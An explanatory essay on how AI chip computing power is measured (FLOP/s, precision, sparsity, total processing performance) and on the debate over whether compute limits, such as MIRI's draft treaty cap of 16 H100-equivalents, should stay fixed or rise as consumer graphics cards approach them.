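# Performance-based limits on AI chips and the approach of consumer hardware

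## How a chip's computing power is counted and how limits use the count

A performance-based limit on AI chips restricts hardware according to its computing power. People may freely sell, export or own hardware below a set threshold, but for hardware above it they need a license, must let inspectors monitor the machine, or may not have it at all. The United States has applied such thresholds to chip exports since October 2022, and some researchers who want to halt the development of far more capable AI have drafted treaties that would also apply them to possession.

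The people who wrote these limits had data centers in mind, where companies run thousands of specialized chips together. But gaming cards, laptops and desktop workstations contain closely related chips, and manufacturers make those faster every few years, so a limit that at first covered only data center chips can later cover those in home computers. People disagree about whether that is a flaw in the limit or a reason to have one. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the numbers count, because one chip can have half a dozen "speeds" depending on who is quoting them.

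### What a GPU does when it trains a model

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images for games. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel.

This design also suits neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids (matrices). To run the network, the computer turns the input into a grid of numbers, multiplies it by the first grid of weights, applies a simple function, and passes the result to the next grid. Training adds a second pass, in which the computer measures how far the output was from the right answer, works backward through the same grids to find which way each weight should move, and shifts them all slightly. It then repeats both passes with new data, often for weeks. Nearly all of the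 arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) attributes the GPU's advantage over ordinary processors to this.

Matrix multiplication repeats one step many times, called a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Since 2017 NVIDIA, whose data-center GPUs are by far the most widely used chips for AI, has built its GPUs with units called Tensor Cores, which each do many multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers per tick. The result has 16 entries and each takes four multiply-accumulates, so one core did 64 per tick.

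Chip speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers that a chip can do per second. By convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A chip's headline speed can be calculated from its hardware. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, has 680 Tensor Cores. Each does 128 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock runs at about 2.41 billion ticks a second. Multiplying these three numbers and doubling the result gives 419 trillion FLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's published specifications.

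That figure is a maximum, since it assumes that every unit is in use on every clock cycle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, warns that real performance depends heavily on software, the model's design, memory and the links between chips. Legal limits still use the peak figure, presumably because it is the one number that every manufacturer publishes and regulators can compare across products.

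Limits on hardware use a rate, in FLOP/s, while limits on training runs use a total, in FLOP. The NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip from 2022 that has become the standard chip for comparison, does 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day at full speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. One H100 would need about 128 years for that. Developers finish in weeks by using thousands of chips at once, so anyone who wants to limit training has to consider the number of chips as well as the speed of each.

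### Precision, and dense and sparse figures

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the computer stores a coarser approximation but can work faster. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, it explained that going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the rate of calculation. The H100 does 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8.

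Numbers with fewer bits cause larger rounding errors, which affect training more than inference (running a finished model). NVIDIA's chips since 2024 also have hardware for 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA recommends its own 4-bit format mainly for inference, and reports that accuracy there is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result. A chip's 4-bit speed is therefore usable mostly for inference.

The second complication is sparsity. Many of the numbers in a trained network are close to zero, and a developer can set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. NVIDIA's chips can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, which makes the chips up to twice as fast. A dense figure counts every operation, while a sparse figure assumes that the chip can skip half of them and is therefore usually double the dense one. Developers seldom train large models with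 weights pruned in this way, so the dense figure is the relevant one for training.

Manufacturers tend to print the larger number. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, with an asterisk, and omits the dense figure of 989. The company's 2022 announcement listed both figures, as rounded preliminary values of 2,000 and 1,000.

### Memory and the links between chips

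A chip's capabilities depend on more than its arithmetic speed. Its accelerator memory, which it reads directly, limits the size of model it can hold. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for the 8-bit version, while the RTX 5090 has 32, slightly too little for even the 4-bit version. Training takes several times more memory than storing the weights, because the chip must also keep intermediate results and a running record of how each weight has been changing.

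Some laptops and workstations get around small graphics memory with unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. This pool can be several times larger than a gaming card's memory, but it is usually slower.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which numbers travel between memory and the arithmetic units. The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. It can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so it must do nearly 600 operations with every number it fetches to keep all its arithmetic units busy. For the RTX 5090 the ratio is about 470. Data-center chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in the same package as the processor, while gaming cards use cheaper graphics memory on the circuit board. Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory on both kinds of chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found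 that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. A limit based only on FLOP/s will therefore tend to overrate newer chips on memory-heavy work.

Chips also differ in their interconnect, the links that carry data between them. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, which must constantly exchange partial results. The H100 has a dedicated link that carries 900 gigabytes per second to neighboring chips, seven times what it can send through PCIe, the standard slot inside a desktop computer. The RTX 5090's specifications list only PCIe.

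The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, legally defines two kinds of bandwidth in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). "Total DRAM bandwidth" covers all traffic between a chip and its main memory, whether that memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. "Interconnect bandwidth" covers all traffic into and out of the chip, except traffic to and from other chips in the same package. Of the two, the rule limits DRAM bandwidth. A chip qualifies for more lenient treatment of sales to China only if its total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second and its computing power is also below a set limit.

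### Total processing performance

The measure of computing power in that rule, and in most US chip controls, is total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is simply the FLOP/s figure on a datasheet, in trillions. For the H100 at 16 bits:

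- 989 trillion FLOP/s corresponds to 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.
- 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

At 8 bits the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same answer apart from rounding. Multiplying by the bit length is meant to give a chip the same score whichever format the manufacturer advertises, since halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI uses TPP in its own price comparisons for this reason, and describes it as a count of bit-operations per second.

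If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The H100, for example, can also do 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work at 67 trillion FLOP/s, but that would score only 4,288. The rate used must be the highest that the manufacturer claims for dense calculations. If a chip contains several processing units, their scores are added together.

Some press articles give the H100 a TPP of about 7,900, half the correct value. The writers probably knew that NVIDIA advertises sparse speeds and halved the figure of 989 teraflops to get the dense speed, but 989 is already the dense speed. A smaller discrepancy arises because NVIDIA sells more than one version of the H100. The SXM version, which plugs into purpose-built servers, has a TPP of 15,824, while the NVL version, a card for ordinary servers, has a TPP of about 13,400.

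TPP doesn't account for memory, so chips that differ in performance can have the same TPP. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic hardware as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data about 40% faster. This makes the H200 clearly better for running large models.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes every logic die (a single piece of silicon) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in general use since roughly the 16-nanometer generation. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, reported from a government briefing that the area includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4. The RTX 5090's is about 8.9.

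Density is a rough gauge of how modern a chip is, since newer designs and factories fit more arithmetic into the same area. According to CSET, officials adopted it because they worried that buyers would stay under a per-chip limit by using larger numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would have covered discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming chips. So the bureau added a second, lower threshold, a TPP of 1,600, that covers data-center chips only if their density is at least 5.92. At that density, a die as large as the H100's would have a TPP of about 4,800, which is the main US threshold.

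### Converting an advertised number

NVIDIA's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* lists the gaming card at "3352 AI TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second. The card has less than half the computing power of the H100, a data-center chip rated at 989, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 3,352 trillion operations per second listed for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is a 4-bit figure that assumes sparsity. Halving it gives 1,676 trillion dense operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 4, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704, which is 0.42 times the H100's 15,824. NVIDIA's technical specifications list both 4-bit figures, along with dense figures of 838 trillion at 8 bits and 419 trillion at 16 bits, which give the same TPP.

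The conversion also shows how much of the apparent gain between generations comes from a change of number format. The RTX 5090's predecessor, the RTX 4090, has no 4-bit hardware, and its highest sparse figure is 1,321 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Comparing each card's highest figure makes the RTX 5090 look two and a half times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared both cards at 8 bits and found a 27% increase, which matches the increase in TPP from 5,285 to 6,704.

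Halving the sparse figure and multiplying by the number of bits gives the correct TPP for every gaming card here, but not for every chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, a data-center chip from 2025, does 15 quadrillion dense operations per second at 4 bits and 20 quadrillion sparse ones. Halving the sparse figure would give a TPP of 40,000 instead of the correct 60,000. It is safer to start from the dense figure where one is available.

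### The H100-equivalent and its two versions

Policy writers often prefer to count in H100-equivalents, a more intuitive unit than TPP. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and an RTX 5090 is 0.42 of one. The unit is ambiguous because computing power can be compared by dividing a chip's dense 16-bit speed by 989 trillion FLOP/s or by dividing its TPP by 15,824. The two methods agree for the H100 by definition, and they have agreed so far for gaming cards because those chips double their speed each time the number of bits halves.

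Blackwell Ultra breaks the pattern because it is 50% faster than the original Blackwell chip at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits, where both do 5 quadrillion dense operations per second. Since the highest score counts, its TPP comes from its 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents. Measured at 16 bits, it equals only about 2.5 H100s, assuming that Blackwell chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. NVIDIA rates the chip at 7.5 times an H100 by comparing its 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

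| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense 4-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents, 16-bit version | H100-equivalents, TPP version | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | none | 5,285 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 419 | 1,676 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 32 GB |
| H100 (data center) | 989 | none | 15,824 | 1 | 1 | 80 GB |
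| Blackwell (data center) | about 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 192 GB |
| Blackwell Ultra (data center) | about 2,500 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 288 GB |

Del Sozzo and colleagues make a related criticism of "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive. The estimate mixes speeds at 16 bits with speeds at lower precisions, down to 4 bits, which gives a growth rate nearly double the one they find at fixed precision. They also doubt that gains from lowering precision can continue, since few bits are left to remove.

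For a limit on training, the 16-bit version of "H100-equivalent" seems to describe a chip like Blackwell Ultra better, at least while developers do most of their training at 8 and 16 bits. If 4-bit training becomes routine, the TPP version will be more accurate. If a law or treaty uses "H100-equivalent" without specifying the version, the count for this chip could differ by about 50% depending on which one is applied.

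### Limits on one chip and limits on many

Limits also differ in whether they count chips singly or together. A per-chip limit applies to each chip, regardless of who owns it or how many they have. The US export threshold, a TPP of 4,800, is a per-chip limit. The RTX 5090 exceeds it by 40%, and the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. An aggregate limit applies to the combined computing power of the chips that someone holds or links together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

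Sixteen H100-equivalents equal a TPP of 253,184. A person could own 37 RTX 5090s and stay under that limit, although each card exceeds the US per-chip threshold. The same person could own four Blackwell Ultra chips if H100-equivalents are calculated from TPP, or six if they are calculated from 16-bit performance.

A per-chip limit is fairly easy to apply because an official can check a chip's datasheet without knowing anything about the buyer. Its weakness, as CSET describes, is that many weaker chips can replace a few strong ones. For the same reason, regulators have had to define what counts as "one chip". CSET notes that the calculation under the US rules covers everything up to a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by mounting several small processors side by side. An aggregate limit addresses substitution directly, but someone then has to find out who owns which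 chips, and that gets harder as the hardware becomes more common.

A rule can also combine the two approaches. The 2026 US rule on sales to China sets a per-chip threshold at a TPP of 21,000 and also caps volume. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of the total the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States.

Consumer hardware reaches per-chip limits much sooner than aggregate limits. A per-chip limit covers a gaming card, and everyone who buys it, once that card exceeds the threshold. An aggregate limit affects only people who collect cards, until the distant point when a single machine holds the whole allowance. Both limits stay fixed in law while hardware improves. The TPP of NVIDIA's top gaming card rose from about 2,280 for the RTX 3090 to 5,285 for the RTX 4090 and 6,704 for the RTX 5090, nearly tripling in two generations. If that continues,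 should a limit stay where it is and cover consumer machines, rise to exclude them, fall because better training methods get more from the same chip, or measure something other than operations per second?

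## The case for a fixed limit that may later be lowered

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would keep the limit at 16 H100-equivalents as hardware gets faster, and lower it if training methods get better. This follows from their aim of preventing anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans, which they think would probably kill everyone if built with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would stop work toward such an AI until someone knows how to build it safely, and they expect that this could take decades. The treaty would fail if any group, anywhere, built one before then.

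Nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so the draft restricts training. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23, because many of them have public weights that no government can recall. The chip limit backs up these ceilings. Inspectors can't count the operations on a computer they don't know about, but if that computer is slow enough, a forbidden run on it would take years.

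### What the limit covers

Under the draft, any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to inspectors. The draft also caps memory. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. Two servers with eight H100s each in one building would come to exactly 16 and stay within the limit, but a third would put them over it.

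Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it is, with monitoring, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Hardware totaling 16 H100-equivalents or less could remain unmonitored in a home or office, but its owner could not pool it with other chips to exceed the limit, rotate it among sites to avoid monitoring, or use it for forbidden training.

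### Why 16

The number comes partly from the training ceilings. MIRI's team assumes that an unmonitored cluster trains at 8 bits and half its peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then do 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that two years would be unprecedentedly long for a training run, and that someone might detect it.

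The same calculation works for clusters of 8 and 64 H100-equivalents, the other two sizes that people have proposed:

| Unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of an older model) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
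| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |

The 10^23 column appears to show a weakness. With 16 H100s, a small group could give a published model the forbidden amount of further training in about ten weeks, which is practical. The reassuring two-year figure applies only to models trained from scratch.

The case against raising the limit as ordinary hardware catches up with it rests on a premise from Scher and colleagues' discussion of existing chips. They argue that governments can't ignore these chips, even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the world's stock. The same reasoning applies to gaming cards. If some amount of computing power is enough to train a dangerous model, it is enough whether it comes from data-center chips or from a few graphics cards that any shop sells. If anything, the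 cards being common makes things worse, because more people could try. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), the team's most recent statement of the view, similarly argues that even if most AI chips stay in data centers that are easy to track, enough untracked chips for one large training run could defeat the whole scheme.

The team also thinks that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a limit set too low would keep a few people from finishing interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. They suggest that individuals should own no more than about eight unmonitored H100s, and point out that nine would cost at least $270,000. A footnote to *Article II* of the treaty text that accompanies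 the book describes 16 H100s as twice the book's clearly safe limit, but likely to remain safe for some time.

This argument depends heavily on its premises. Someone who thinks that 16 H100s have almost no chance of producing a catastrophe within the next decade will care much more about the hampered projects, especially once the limit affects everyone with a good graphics card rather than "a few people". The argument also doesn't determine where to set the limit, because the same reasoning would favor eight H100s over 16, and four over eight. Setting it requires reasons against going lower, which for MIRI's team are the burden on ordinary people and the difficulty of enforcement.

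On cost, the team observes that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. The notes to the treaty text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that nobody would exceed the limit by accident "by having a few old gaming consoles laying around." That was plainly true in 2025, but it depends on prices and hardware at the time. Reaching 16 H100-equivalents with NVIDIA's top gaming card would have taken about 111 RTX 3090s, then 47 RTX 4090s, and then 37 RTX 5090s. The draft has no mechanism that raises the limit as this number falls.

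Enforcement also gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 knowing it would be hard to enforce, and MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small.

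*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how such treaties might work in practice. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, it uses the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This was a single small test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a cluster of 16 is far too small to find by looking for buildings, so governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews. Other groups that want similar treaties would start regulating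 at roughly 100 or 1,000 H100-equivalents, where these problems are somewhat smaller.

### No clear line between AI chips and other chips

A treaty could spare consumers by covering only "AI chips" and not gaming cards, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw that line. They define AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, but add that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. They would instead require governments to monitor any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and could be configured to train or run AI.

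This prevents manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling data-center chips under a gaming label. It also means that gaming cards count toward the limit from the start, even though a single card is far below it.

The team's public material has sometimes made the gap between the two kinds of hardware sound wider than it is. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also written for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers, and conclude that tracking the chips would have few side effects. That comparison is with a computer's main processor, but people who run AI at home mostly use the graphics card. By TPP, an H100 is only 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090.

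Critics raised this in an online forum, and a contributor to the passage largely agreed. The contributor thought that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold, and noted that NVIDIA sells desktop GPUs for AI work that are often within a factor of three of its data-center chips. They expected a treaty to control these desktop GPUs as AI chips. The contributor thought that having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but that having to ban consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. They held these opinions weakly and wanted to leave the exact definition to the treaty's technical body.

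The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at home, but this allowance mainly protects chips they already own. For new chips, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow every AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster, and Barnett describes the aim as ensuring that only monitored data centers receive new chips. Taken literally, this means that once the technical body classifies a gaming card as an AI chip, shops could no longer sell new ones to the public, even though a single card has less than a thirtieth of the computing power that the limit allows.

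The technical body could base its decision on two features that Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors could currently use to recognize AI chips: large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. Gaming cards have the circuits but use ordinary graphics memory, so they meet only one of the two criteria.

### Monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent

The draft also has a lower threshold, which consumer hardware will reach much sooner than the limit of 16. To prevent private citizens from buying chips one at a time and assembling a forbidden cluster, the draft requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips. The notes to the draft apply this requirement to sales above one H100-equivalent.

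The notes don't specify whether the limit applies to each chip or to each purchase. If it applies to each purchase, a customer who buys three RTX 5090s at once already exceeds it, with 1.27 H100-equivalents. If it applies to each chip, no gaming card is close yet, since the RTX 5090 is at 0.42. A card would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as the 5090 to reach the limit, and two more generations with gains like the last two would be enough.

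Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every such chip and decided against it. They don't expect many loose H100-equivalents to remain once governments have catalogued the large clusters, and they think whistleblowers would help expose new ones. That is reasonable while an H100-equivalent means a $30,000 part made for data centers, but not once a popular gaming card reaches the threshold, because private homes would then contain a great many loose H100-equivalents. Governments would have to monitor far more sales, treat "reasonable efforts" as permission to do very little, or raise the threshold.

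### How the limit can change

The draft does let officials change the limit, and the expected change is a cut, for example to eight H100-equivalents. That would allow one standard eight-chip H100 server, or 18 RTX 5090s, and would double all the times in the 16-chip row of the table above.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body, whom the draft calls the Director-General, can change the limit at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country can veto. Since the Director-General needs a security reason to act alone, the emergency power can in practice only lower the limit, and nobody could use it to exempt a new generation of gaming cards. Raising the limit would take the ordinary route, in which the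 technical body proposes a change and each council member can block it.

It is doubtful that an emergency cut would achieve much in thirty days. The draft gives governments 120 days to round up clusters when the treaty begins, and clusters of 9 to 16 chips would be harder to find than most. Unless the United States and China agreed quickly, the cut would expire before inspectors had found much. It might still serve as a warning, and it would put the burden on the two governments to explain why they were letting it lapse.

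Officials would also need a way to know when to lower the limit. Article XIII of the book's version of the treaty would let the treaty's agency test models trained within the rules and use the results to decide whether to revise the chip limit. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the technical body can see whether training methods are improving despite the treaty. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP were far more capable than older models trained with the same amount of compute, that would be a reason to lower the limit.

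Cuts are to be expected because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, and reason that the size of cluster governments must monitor falls with it. At that rate, a limit that kept pace would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 in three years, which is less than the computing power of two RTX 5090s.

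No one on MIRI's team wants to lower the limit until it covers consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor these computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. Barnett describes an end point at which a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible by then. The team instead proposes banning research to halt the improvements that would lead there. In the book's version, the ban would cover training methods for consumer hardware and the design of faster AI chips.

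So the limit of 16 is stable only if the research ban mostly works. If it does, officials may never need to lower the limit more than once, and slower progress in chip design might also delay the point at which gaming cards reach the sales line. If the ban fails, officials will have to lower the limit quickly through the range where enforcement is already weakest, and within a few years it will cover home computers even if gaming cards get no faster.

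### The dispute over 16 or 64

Some readers of the draft accept the idea of a cap and think that 16 is too low. One of them made the case in an online forum with a short calculation. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each and half of peak speed, do 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so they would need about 1,980 years to match such a run. That is far longer than any plausible ban. And since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no need for so much margin. If the goal is that an unmonitored cluster should take about 50 years to produce a frontier model, and training methods are ten times more efficient than today's best, the limit could be about 64 H100s:

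- Ten times more efficient training cuts 1,980 years to 198.
- Four times as many chips cut 198 years to about 50.

MIRI's side replied that the draft forbids training far below the frontier. Its ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and 5 × 10^26 is 500 times as much. A cluster of 64 chips would finish a forbidden run in six months, and several groups could do that unnoticed. They also pointed out that developers now train at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast, so the reader's scenario for 64 chips would take about 25 years instead of 50.

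The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which models are dangerous. The reader's benchmark is the largest model that had done no great harm. MIRI's team sets its ceiling well below that, partly because they think the best current models may already be close to dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. They also expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a much more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect, which they guess would be a year or two after they wrote.

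The tenfold allowance for better methods is the weakest part of the case for 64. If methods improve threefold each year, the allowance would be used up in about two years, while the treaty might have to last for decades. A research ban could slow the improvement, but the higher limit would then depend on the ban even more than the lower one does.

The reader has a point that the evidence for 10^24 is thin. MIRI's team calls its thresholds a best guess and is open to changing them. It describes the ceiling as a gamble that this much computing is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. If negotiators moved the ceiling to 10^25, still well below the largest runs, the same two-year delay would allow a cluster of 160 H100-equivalents. Even a very well-equipped hobbyist would stay under that limit for much longer, and it would be closer to what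 governments might be able to detect.

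## The case for raising the limit as hardware improves

Even a limit of 160 H100-equivalents would eventually cover gaming computers if it stayed fixed, because gaming cards keep getting faster. Other researchers would raise the limit as hardware improves, so that it applies to unusually large collections of chips and not ordinary machines. They mostly want to govern the biggest AI projects of the day, whereas MIRI wants to keep everyone below a particular level of AI.

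### Governing the frontier as it moves

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. They study a proposed second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Governments would have to decide which chips need one, just as they do when they set a performance limit.

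Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability every year, and a common criticism is that this makes such limits obsolete. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same methods usually help the largest developers too. If a new method lets 100 chips do what used to take 300, a company with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 300,000, and it is as far ahead as before. It can use its stronger models for defense, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governing the "ever-moving frontier" will likely be enough, without defending a static level indefinitely.

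Raising the limit works only if defense keeps up with attackers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which deals with limits on training runs, Heim and Koessler (2024) think that AI may help defenders less than attackers, about equally, or more. Defense is probably easier in software than in biology, because a patch can reach millions of machines in a day, much faster than a vaccine can be distributed.

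The argument also assumes that the frontier keeps advancing. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the largest developers would have to stop as well. They would keep their existing models and have far more chips to run them on than a secret group would, but the group would gain on them every year as its methods improved. The argument is therefore much weaker if governments halt AI development than if they let it continue under rules.

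Aarne and Petrie think gaming cards may well pass whatever threshold defines an AI-relevant chip, but that governments could likely exempt them anyway. They doubt that anyone will ever be able to train a model that is very powerful for its time across a large number of home computers. A state or company buying enough gaming cards for a large cluster would be conspicuous, and more so the larger its share of the market. Individuals could still get enough computing power to run or adapt models, but Aarne and Petrie expect few of them to obtain a powerful model's weights if its developer guards them well. That protection is absent when developers publish the weights.

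### What inspectors can check and what people will accept

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, approach the question from the inspector's side. They ask how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, and confine themselves to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A lower threshold, they warn, could intrude on consumer hardware. One hundred high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, counted in dense 8-bit operations:

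- 100 RTX 4090s × 660 trillion = 66,000 trillion operations per second.
- 66,000 / 1,979 = 33 H100s.

One hundred RTX 5090 gaming cards are equivalent to 42 H100s, so to verify how people use tens of AI chips, inspectors would also have to verify that nobody has secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. MIRI's limit is lower, at 16 H100-equivalents. A gaming café with 40 RTX 5090 computers would exceed it, with 17 H100-equivalents in one room.

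Baker and colleagues add that enforcement depends on the limit's size relative to the world's total AI computing, as well as its absolute size. Inspectors often work from samples and approximate readings, such as a data center's power use, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000, or more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit of 16. This is a good reason to doubt that inspections alone could enforce such a limit, though whistleblowers and sales records don't have the same margin of error.

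Regulators also have more cases to review as hardware improves if a limit stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 165 AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, and 81 trained with more than 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 models each year. An agency that can examine 15 models a year may not be able to examine 80. Fixed hardware limits have the same problem on a larger scale because millions of people buy gaming cards.

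Those people would also have to tolerate the rule. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten would support chip controls only if they applied to hardware too powerful to run at home and were "not some fixed benchmark that tech advancement will eventually outpace." The commenter's test was whether a machine could run on a normal 120-volt outlet. One comment is poor evidence of public opinion, but the position is easy to understand. Officials who raised computer export limits after 1991 faced a similar problem, because the controls covered widely available machines.

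The outlet test is too generous. An ordinary American 15-amp circuit supplies at most 1,800 watts and an H100 draws up to 700, so two H100s would pass. A workable rule has to refer to the machines people actually buy.

### Four ways to move the limit

Heim and Koessler distinguish between a fixed limit that regulators revise and a limit that a rule adjusts automatically. An automatic limit can follow consumer devices, data-center chips or the world's total computing power. The effect of this choice is easiest to see if all the rules start at 16 H100-equivalents today.

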